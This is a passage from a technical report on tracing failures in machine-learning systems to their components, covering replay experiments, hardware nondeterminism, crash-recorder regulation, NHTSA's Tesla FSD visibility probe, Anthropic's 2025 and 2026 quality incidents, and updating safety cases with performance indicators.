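*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports an early experiment with component replacement on a system that captions photographs. A visual detector listed words that seemed to fit the picture, a language model turned them into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chose the best one. For 1,000 photographs, the researchers paid people online to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system and asked people to judge the new captions.

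| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected improving the detector to help more than improving the reranker. The experiment showed that they were wrong. It cost $1,850 and didn't require anyone to build a better component. The method works only if people can understand and correct a component's outputs, which they could do with the braking car's boxes but not with the numbers inside its network.

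The table shows where a repair would help most, not where the errors began. People who corrected the reranker's choice could see the photograph and pick a caption that avoided the earlier components' mistakes. An investigator of the braking car could be misled in the same way by replacing the tracker's output with the pedestrian's true position. The car would then brake in every replay, including those in which the tracker had received no boxes and done nothing wrong. To test the tracker, the investigator has to work out what a correct tracker would have produced from the boxes this one received.

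Two simultaneous faults can mislead the investigator in opposite ways. In the table's middle column, a smear hides the pedestrian and a software bug makes the tracker discard the track, so either fault alone would prevent braking. In the right-hand column, low sun halves the contrast and the network performs poorly on low-contrast images, so the failure occurs only when both conditions are present.

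| Corrected in the replay | Smear and tracker bug | Low sun and weak network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No braking | No braking |
| The image | No braking | Brakes |
| The other component | No braking | Brakes |
| Both | Brakes | Brakes |

An investigator who corrects one component at a time would clear both components in the first case, although both need repair. In the second case, the investigator would blame whichever component they corrected first. Testing every combination of corrections reveals both patterns. Five components have 32 combinations, few enough to test on a 30-second clip. The limits in the input contract can then help assign the low-sun case, as they did for rain on the lens.

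Correcting the image is harder than correcting the boxes, because nobody can recover the frame that a clean lens would have produced. The investigator has to film the scene again or edit the picture, and the reliability of the conclusion depends on how closely this substitute matches the missing frame.

A correct output can also make the system worse if a later component compensates for an earlier one's errors. Suppose the braking car's network draws boxes 4 pixels too low, and the tracker's developers subtract 4 pixels to compensate. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the feet of a pedestrian 25 metres away should appear 56 pixels below the horizon. If the network draws a correct box, the tracker still subtracts 4 pixels and calculates a distance of 1,400 / 52, or 26.9 metres, so the car brakes 1.9 metres late.

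Nushi and colleagues observed a similar effect. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After people corrected the list, the caption became worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Across all 1,000 photographs, correcting only the words for activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1 per cent.

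### Automated root cause analysis

Recent tools automate parts of this work for driving systems, usually on the assumption that a single module caused the failure. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for finding collisions that stem from a particular module, attributes a collision to a module only if no other module failed beforehand, so many collisions remain unassigned. In some of these, the car might have driven normally if one module had received the true values, so component replacement could help explain them.

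The mapping study notes that the leading tools for causal analysis look for the single most likely cause, and that several causes at once are statistically rare. This approach is less reasonable for a car with built-in checks than for ordinary software bugs, because when such a car fails, a check has often failed as well. In the fault tree for the braking car, 71 per cent of failures involve both an obstructed camera and a monitor that misses the obstruction.

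The earliest abnormal value in a record may not reveal the origin of a failure, since a module may behave oddly without affecting the outcome or may be compensating for another module's error. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes HINT, a tool that identifies several possibly faulty modules and compares each hypothesis with the recorded behaviour, based on when the inconsistency appeared, what the module does and how much of the failure the hypothesis explains. The result is the most plausible explanation of the record, but a replay with the suspected output corrected would test it more directly.

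Investigators can't always reconstruct a real accident and rerun it to test a suspected cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) presents a workflow for heavy vehicles that uses only the recording of the incident, though its ranked hypotheses then remain untested. The earlier tool ROCAS instead reruns a simulated scenario repeatedly while changing software and physical parameters, and DiaVio diagnoses violations found in simulation. The 2026 paper also cites a study by Timperley and colleagues of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair changed a single file. Investigators therefore need records from more than the component that developers eventually repair.

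### Why a replay may not repeat the error

If the error recurs in a replay, the investigator can study it there. If it doesn't, the hardware may still be at fault. On one of the faulty GPUs described earlier, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the investigator needs 149 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the error at least once. The replay may also need to reproduce the original temperature and load, because a defect might appear only in a hot processor, and frames might queue up only while other programs are running.

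The tracker's output depends on previous frames, so a replay that starts at the moment of the miss runs the tracker with the wrong internal state. The investigator must either restore the tracker's recorded state or start the replay several seconds earlier.

Even healthy hardware can give different results for the same input. Processors often handle several inputs together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a program can give the same result every time it runs a given batch, but different results for one input when the rest of the batch changes.

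*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) measured this effect in matrix multiplication, the main operation in most neural networks. For six matrix shapes on three types of GPU, it compared a row of numbers computed alone with the same row computed in twelve batch sizes between 1 and 64, checking every bit. With cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library, the result differed at eleven of the twelve batch sizes for every combination of shape and GPU. ReproFuse, software that keeps the order of addition fixed, gave identical bits in all 18 combinations. For batches of up to 16 on two of the GPUs, choosing the fastest method for each batch size was 5 to 25 per cent faster than keeping the order fixed.

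Language models can turn these small differences into different texts, because each word depends on the words before it. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that answers vary mainly because server load, and hence batch size, changes. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs, while software unaffected by batch size gave the same output every time.

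A detector is less exposed because it processes each frame in one pass, so a tiny difference normally stays tiny. The difference matters mainly when a pedestrian's score is close to the threshold. An 8-bit integer version of the detector largely avoids the problem. But if the car runs a 16-bit floating-point version on one frame at a time, and the investigator replays thousands of frames in batches of 64 to save time, the change in batch size alone will move some scores near 0.5 across the threshold. A car with six cameras could have the same problem on the road if one late frame reduced the batch from six to five.

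The hardware must match as well. *EigenAI* (2026) attributes some of the variation to differences in rounding between GPU generations and recommends using only one generation. *DiFR* (2025) concludes that an exact comparison works when the model, software and device are all fixed, while a mixed set of devices requires a statistical comparison. A carmaker can meet the conditions for an exact comparison by keeping spare processors and archived software for as long as the cars are in use.

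Investigators should compare scores as well as boxes. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites an earlier finding that a language model's word probabilities can reveal numerical differences even when the text is the same. Replaying the failure in 32-bit arithmetic is another useful check. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that 32-bit numbers largely removed the variation seen with 16-bit numbers. If the detection threshold is 0.5 and a missed pedestrian scores 0.501 in the 32-bit replay, rounding may have caused the miss, but it is an unlikely explanation if the score is 0.8.

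An error that doesn't recur should be attributed to a transient hardware fault only if the records contain a trace of one, such as a raised error counter or a failed checksum. Otherwise, the cause should be recorded as "unknown".

### What the law requires cars to record

The European Union has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024, and UN Regulation No. 160 sets common rules for them. These devices store values such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. They are more useful for collisions between vehicles than for collisions with pedestrians. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, explain that recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h and carries them along, it slows by only 1.4 km/h.

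Even a triggered recorder would show the same failure to brake whether the cause was condensation, a weak network or a flipped bit. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026) summarises a proposed amendment that excludes vehicle identity, location and the date and time of the event from the regulation's scope. Without the location and time, an investigator would need another source to work out the sun's position.

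The UN rules for driverless vehicles, Regulation No. 185, require a second recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), but are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted and take effect unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, covers countries including the United States. The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that this text doesn't change American law unless the government writes it into national rules.

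The new recorder stores much more. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* lists time-stamped events, such as switching the system on or leaving the design domain, and continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around a collision or other trigger. Chen and Hynd add the system's health and the faults it has detected. A proposed correction to the draft regulation, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. Under the global draft, according to Sidley, manufacturers must also supply the data in standard formats, with the information needed to interpret them.

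These records should show whether the automated system was driving and how it responded, and they could expose a badly fogged lens. But an investigator needs the exact pixels at the network's input, the scores and the software versions to tell a network error from a processor error. An image that is clear enough for a person may be too compressed to replay through the network. A seven-second recording is too short to show that somebody knocked the camera ten minutes earlier. A missed detection that doesn't lead to a collision may never trigger the recorder, although it is evidence about the same network.

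Gaps in a record can also be ambiguous. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R169* (2026) describes a proposal under which recorders in heavy vehicles need not store a value if no sensor is designed to supply it or if the sensor was not working at the time. The difference matters when tracing a failure, so the recorder should also store the reason for a blank entry.

Regulation No. 185 does not cover the braking car, because the car only assists a human driver. Unless its maker decides to record more, an investigator may have only the event data recorder. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), from the engineering association SAE, offers a voluntary model. It defines a minimum set of data for automated vehicles, on the grounds that the driving system could be the only source of evidence about a collision.

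The EU AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, cites late technical standards among its reasons for easing the requirements. The duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include managing road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

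Cars are largely exempt from these logging duties. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws in Section B of Annex I, so most of its requirements don't apply to cars directly. Lawmakers must instead take those requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules. Where the logging duties do apply, the Act mostly describes the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, and doesn't list the inputs and intermediate outputs that a replay requires.

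Regulators have begun to discuss this problem for networks that drive directly from images. In October 2026, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan submitted a paper to the UN's working group that raised concerns about reproducibility and root cause analysis after accidents involving such systems. Japan proposed identifying the main issues, discussing possible special requirements and then considering amendments. A sensible requirement would be to store the network's exact input and the versions of its software and weights, since a replay needs both.

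## Two investigations: camera visibility at Tesla and serving faults at Anthropic

Investigators outside the company that built a system may never see the records needed for a replay. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has spent two years examining crashes of Tesla cars in glare, fog and dust, and much of the technical evidence remains confidential. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, could inspect its whole system when users complained of worse answers in 2025. It still took about a month to find and fix the first of three faults because the faults overlapped.

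### What NHTSA alleges about Tesla's cars

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system drives the car under a driver's supervision and senses the road only with cameras. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one of them, the Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian.

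NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) adds that the agency will examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

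NHTSA's allegation has narrowed. In its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the alleged defect was a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility conditions", which could cover a network that recognised fog but drove badly in it. The 2026 wording concerns only the degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and warn the driver. In the braking car's safety case, the sensor chain may deliver a bad frame as long as it reports the problem, and NHTSA's allegation concerns the equivalent of that report. The agency writes that the incident data "raise concerns", but it has not determined that the cars have a defect.

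### Five places where the failure could have started

The table lists the candidates, with the relevant questions from NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with 24 numbered requests.

| Candidate | Public evidence | What the July letter requests |
|---|---|---|
| Camera physics | NHTSA writes that camera performance drops significantly in glare and airborne obscurants | Detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
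| Driving network | In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | Crash video and the path the system planned |
| Degradation detector | In crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions, or gave no alert until just before impact | Training data, error counts and thresholds |
| Warning to the driver | A 2024 update changed an alert from red to yellow and removed its chime | Time from recognition to alert, and the reasons for the change |
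| Decision to drop radar | Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced the detector then | All material related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us" |

NHTSA's public summaries join detection and warning failures with "and/or", so a reader cannot tell in how many crashes the detector missed the problem and in how many it detected the problem but the alert came too late. Missed detections would call for a better detector, while late warnings would call for a faster or more conspicuous alert.

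A fault in the detector could still be a machine learning fault. The July letter includes requests for the training, validation and test data of two versions of the detector, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and for the number of examples with fog, glare or dust. These requests suggest that the detector is itself a trained classifier, in which case it could have the same kind of training gap as the driving network.

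NHTSA also asks about changes that Tesla made to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking. Suppose visibility becomes dangerously poor once in 100 hours, and a detector catches 80 per cent of these occasions and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. About 44 per cent of its alarms are then genuine. A more sensitive setting might catch 95 per cent but raise five false alarms in the same time, so only about 16 per cent of its alarms would be genuine. Drivers might learn to ignore the alarms, so a change to the detector can make the warning less effective even if the alert itself stays the same.

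The cameras' range limits what any warning can achieve. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in fog towards a stopped lorry that becomes visible at 60 metres. If the driver needs 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the car travels about 104 metres before it stops. An alert triggered by the lorry's appearance is therefore too late, however quickly the software issues it. The detector must react to the fog before anything appears in it, or the car must already have slowed to about 68 km/h. The letter accordingly asks for each interval separately, from when an obscurity comes into view to recognition, alert and disengagement.

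Radar is less affected by fog and glare, and it could have served as a check on the cameras. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained its removal in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, writing that vision had become so good that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio. Electrek (2026) argues that the document "Radar Saves Us" almost certainly records situations that cameras alone miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. The title is weak evidence, and even if the document showed that radar is beneficial in general, it would not establish that radar would have prevented these nine crashes.

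### Three crashes out of nine

Tesla submitted its report on the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

The analysis resembles a replay with one component replaced, but its result is easy to overinterpret. An earlier alert might have affected a crash without preventing it. For the other six crashes, the published summaries do not state whether the new detector would also have missed the poor visibility or detected it too late to help. NHTSA's concern extends to the updated version. A third is also not a reliable estimate for crashes in general, because even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, the 95 per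 cent confidence interval would run from about 7 to 70 per cent.

The reported crashes are not a random sample. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period.

Crashes in which the detector failed may be especially easy to miss, because searching the logs for a "visibility degraded" signal will find only the crashes in which it worked. The 2024 letter defined the relevant crashes by conditions including those that the vehicle had detected or that consumers had alleged. The July 2026 letter expressly adds conditions identified in assessments after the crash, which should bring in some of the crashes in which the detector failed.

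### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla's detailed answers about the cause are largely confidential. Its general position is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to a news story about another FSD investigation. The story was carried by FIPA, a Canadian information-rights group. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, noted that Tesla's manuals require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

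Such instructions matter for attribution because the driver is part of the system's fallback. But they do not settle whether the fallback was adequate, since a driver who gets no warning may not realise that the cameras capture less than a person can see. The July letter also lists 15 public statements and asks Tesla whether they match what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

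According to the summary that closed NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 and stated that it eliminates the degradation cameras suffer in glare. In a letter, the agency has asked for the tests behind that claim, the versions that include the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. For every crash, the agency also wants the software version, the number and timing of visibility alerts, the speed at impact, the event data, the logs of messages between the car's computers, and the video. It doesn't explicitly ask for the network's exact input or its weights, so the answers may not allow a precise replay.

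Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those for the crash data, the photon-counting tests and the radar material. As of early December, the engineering analysis still appears to be open, and NHTSA does not appear to have sought a recall or published a conclusion.

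### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic serves its models to customers through software that routes each request to a suitable server, runs the network there and selects each token from the network's probabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed several weeks of poor answers to faults in this software, which this report classes as non-model components.

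| Fault | Models affected | Start | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong type of server | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Routing corrected from 4 September |
| Corrupted token generation | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Compiler fault in selecting likely tokens | Haiku 3.5; possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both dates) | Change reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

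The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens. At first, it affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 50 separately routed requests has a one-in-three chance that at least one goes to the wrong server. About 30 per cent of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Later messages in a conversation also tended to go to the same server as the first ("sticky" routing), so some users had many bad answers while others had none, and their reports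 seemed to contradict each other.

The corruption fault came from misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A user who wrote in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

### How the most likely token disappeared

The compiler fault had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token when the "temperature" was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. Engineers later traced this to a mismatch in numerical precision:

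1. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits.
2. The part of the TPU that handles these numbers works natively in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler, XLA, may carry out some operations in 32 bits, and a setting that permits this is on by default.
3. Two operations can then hold different values for the same probability. For example, a value of 0.4010 in 32 bits becomes 0.4004 in bf16.
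4. The operations no longer agree on which token is the most probable, and that token can drop out of consideration. In a simplified case, one operation sets a cut-off at the highest probability, 0.4010. Another compares the rounded value, 0.4004, with the cut-off and discards the token that set it.

Anthropic eventually concluded that the mismatch was expected behaviour of the compiler setting. The error therefore came from an interaction between the compiler and code that assumed equal precision, not from a malfunction in either operation.

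In December 2024 the engineers added a workaround for the missing token. In August 2025 they rewrote the selection code to remove the mismatch. They believed this fixed the root cause, so they also removed the workaround. Its removal exposed a second fault that could also drop the most probable token.

To avoid nonsense, Claude chooses only among the most probable tokens, whose probabilities add up to a total such as 0.99. Each Claude model is spread across tens of chips or more, so sorting all the probabilities takes time. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most likely tokens but can be inaccurate about the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled shortcut returned completely wrong results. The old workaround had hidden this fault, much as the braking car's tracker might hide a constant error in the network's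 boxes.

The fault was hard to reproduce. Its behavior changed depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks and tries the change on a small group of users. These tests did not show the decline that users were reporting. According to Anthropic, this was partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token early in an answer may not spoil the final result. The company also concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

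Random variation in a benchmark score can hide a routing fault. Suppose Claude normally answers 70 per cent of questions correctly, but only 60 per cent when requests are misrouted. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and at 16 per cent it falls by 1.6. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, chance alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.4 points. If engineers instead sent 1,000 requests to each type of server and compared the scores, the 10-point gap would be more than four standard errors.

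An evaluation that bypasses the router cannot detect misrouting. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers and has developed tests that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but engineers did not immediately connect them to a load-balancing change that looked routine. Privacy controls also limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a fault.

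### How Anthropic isolated each cause

The strength of the evidence varies. For the routing fault, Anthropic reports the share of requests sent to the wrong servers on each platform, which is direct evidence of where the error arose. The corruption fault had distinctive symptoms, and new deployment tests check for unexpected characters. Anthropic does not describe step by step how it traced either fault, though it credits users' specific examples with helping to isolate the problems.

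For the compiler fault, engineers reduced the problem to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs) and wrong ones on TPUs, which ruled out the network's weights as the cause. They passed the program to the engineers who had developed the algorithm. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and moved some further operations to 32-bit precision, which made the system slightly less efficient.

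Errors can be firmly attributed to this fault only for Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, Anthropic relied on user reports that were consistent with the fault. Engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 despite an extensive investigation, and they reversed the change there as a precaution. The reversal was reasonable, but a safety case should still list the cause of any remaining Sonnet 4 errors as "unknown".

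### Claude Code in spring 2026

Similar complaints returned the next year. On 14 April 2026, Nolan (2026) reported that users were dissatisfied with Claude's performance, in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes in the product built around the models. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

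On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. It accepted slightly weaker results in exchange for speed, then reversed the decision on 7 April after users objected. Nothing malfunctioned, so in ISO 21448's terms the change would be closer to an insufficiency of specification than to a fault.

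The second change contained an ordinary software bug. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the bug made it do so at every later turn, so Claude kept working while losing its record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Users noticed that Claude was forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic believes the bug also explains separate complaints that usage limits ran out too quickly, because each deletion made the servers reprocess text they would otherwise have stored.

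This bug passed human and automated code reviews, as well as several kinds of automated tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

The third change was an instruction, added on 16 April, to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. Engineers later isolated the instruction by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and they withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The dates alone show that it cannot have caused the complaints that Nolan reported two days before it was added.

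### Causes in parallel and in series

In a fault tree, Anthropic's three faults of 2025 would meet at an OR gate, because any one of them could spoil an answer. A correct repair can therefore look ineffective while another fault remains. When engineers stopped the token corruption on 2 September, some Sonnet 4 users still got poor answers because the routing fault continued. Anyone who judged the repair by total complaints might have concluded that it had addressed the wrong cause.

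The candidate causes of the Tesla crashes plausibly meet at an AND gate. The cameras lose contrast, the network misses the vehicle ahead, no adequate warning comes, and the driver does not brake in time. Correcting any one of these might prevent the crash. So even if a better detector would have helped in three cases, the driving network may still have been inadequate in those cases, and radar might also have made a difference.

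Anthropic could also run experiments that a crash investigator cannot, such as reversing a change and watching the effect on later requests, or running the same small program on two kinds of processor. NHTSA knows of nine crashes, and nobody can safely repeat them on public roads with one component replaced.

In both cases, users and the company held different evidence. Claude's users had the bad answers, while Anthropic had the deployment history and the code. Drivers may remember whether they noticed an alert, but Tesla has the logs that could show when the software issued one. NHTSA can compel Tesla to hand over such records, with penalties for not complying of up to $27,874 per violation per day and about $139 million for a related series of violations. The account describes no comparable power for Claude's users, and outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the percentages it published.

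NHTSA does not necessarily publish what it obtains. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep its marked answers secret "in perpetuity", arguing that they would show competitors how its technology works and how it investigates incidents. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one later response has no public version because the request for secrecy covers all of it. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe redacted federal records of crashes outside this investigation in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly active.

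Tesla's reasons have some merit, since training data and detection thresholds are commercially valuable. But to assess the detector and the warning separately in each of the nine crashes, an outsider would need to know only how long before impact the software recognised poor visibility and how long before it alerted the driver. The July letter asks Tesla about both intervals, and NHTSA could publish them without revealing how the detector works.

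## Updating the safety case after a failure has been assigned

Each time it assigns a failure to a component, the carmaker has to decide which claims in the safety case the finding weakens and which test results still hold. For example, replacing a wiper blade repairs one car, but if the old blade left too much water on the glass and the car did not report it, a claim about every car of that model may be false.

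### What each attribution changes

The table shows the effect on the braking car's claims. Reopening a claim means treating it as unsupported until engineers have re-examined its evidence.

| Attribution | The network's test results | What engineers reopen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault that breaks the input contract | Still valid | The sensor claim, including the check that should have reported the frame |
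| Sensor limit within the design domain | Valid only for the kinds of frame in the tests | The input contract or the network's requirements |
| Processor or compiler fault | Valid for the reference program, but perhaps not for the car | The computation claim and its equivalence test |
| Network miss on a frame that met the contract | Weakened | The network claim |
| Interaction | Valid for each condition alone | Every claim involved, and the argument that the claims fit together |
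| Unknown | In doubt | The system claim and, by default, the network claim |

In the earlier case of the worn wiper, the unreported drops count against the sensor claim but do not invalidate the network's test results. Engineers should pay particular attention to the monitoring software because every car runs it and it may overlook the same pattern of drops in all of them, whereas a worn blade affects only one car.

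When low sun hides a pedestrian, the camera may be working as specified, in daylight that the design domain includes. Engineers then have to change a specification. If they tighten the exposure limit, the car will slow down more often, and they must recalculate the network's failure rate over the remaining frames. If they require the network to handle such frames, they need new test images taken against the sun. They could also exclude low sun from the design domain, but few people would want a car that cannot brake for pedestrians in those conditions.

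A processor fault weakens the claim that the car computes the verified function. One defective chip mainly affects the estimated rate of undetected corruption. A compiler fault, like the one that affected Claude, can be present in every car running the same software, so engineers have to repeat the equivalence test for the whole fleet. They should also check whether the network's test scores came from a version compiled with the same fault. If so, they don't know how the correctly compiled network would perform.

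A failure with an unknown cause already counts towards the car's total. As a cautious default, it should count against the network too. This may lead to unnecessary tests, but excluding a failure that the network did cause could leave a weakness in the whole fleet. In the fleet with 12 misses, five of them disputed, engineers would compare all 12 with the network's limit of 10. The record would still list the cause of those five as "unknown", and engineers could reassign them to another component if new evidence supported it.

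### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to monitor their safety cases with safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity combined with a threshold and a claim in the safety case. A measure of smooth cornering, for example, is an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it. Koopman (2021), a principal contributor to the standard, lists examples such as the rates of missed detections, of several sensors failing together and of maintenance defects.

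The braking car might have these illustrative indicators.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Tracked pedestrians who vanish in mid-road on frames that meet the contract | 5 in 100,000 encounters |
| Sensor chain | Obstructions that mechanics find but the car did not report | 1 in 1,000 services |
| Computation | Processors that fail to reproduce known results in a monthly test | 1 in 10,000 tests |
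| System | Collisions with pedestrians, or emergency braking by the driver, when the car did not brake | 13 in 100,000 encounters |

The system indicator is "lagging" because it counts harm or near misses that have already happened. The other three are "leading" indicators, which can expose a problem before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators alone are not sufficient under UL 4600.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a violated SPI shows that its claim is false, but a claim can also be false when its SPI is not violated. For example, the network indicator above cannot register a pedestrian the network never detects.

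Ratiu and colleagues call for a root cause analysis of every violation, followed by a change to the safety case, the vehicle's operation or the system itself. Operating restrictions can range from a lower speed to grounding the fleet. They also propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One detects violations with no conclusive cause, a sign that the system needs better diagnostics. Another detects violations that continue after a repair, which helps check whether the failure was assigned to the right cause. For example, misses that continue after the carmaker has resealed its cameras suggest that condensation was not the main cause. Ratiu and colleagues have not yet validated these proposals.

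A single failure does not necessarily exceed a rate-based threshold. If the safety case allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, the first incident may be the one it allows. Engineers have to check the whole fleet's record to see whether such incidents happen too often.

### Changing confidence while the system runs

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, update a claim automatically as SPI data arrive. They describe the support for a claim by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations,

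belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

In one example, a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks found 2,334 cones in tests and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then added uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

In a driving simulator, a frame counted as a violation if the network missed at least half of the nearby cones. After every ten frames, the method combined the new evidence with the old and moved belief to disbelief if there had been violations. Belief fell at once after a violation and recovered slowly. The researchers deliberately chose a rule that reacts faster than ordinary Bayesian updating, in which adding ten bad frames to the original test counts would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.952.

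The rule assumes that successive ten-frame windows are independent, but at 30 frames a second neighbouring windows mostly show the same cones, so uncertainty shrinks too quickly. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which is not available to a car on the road.

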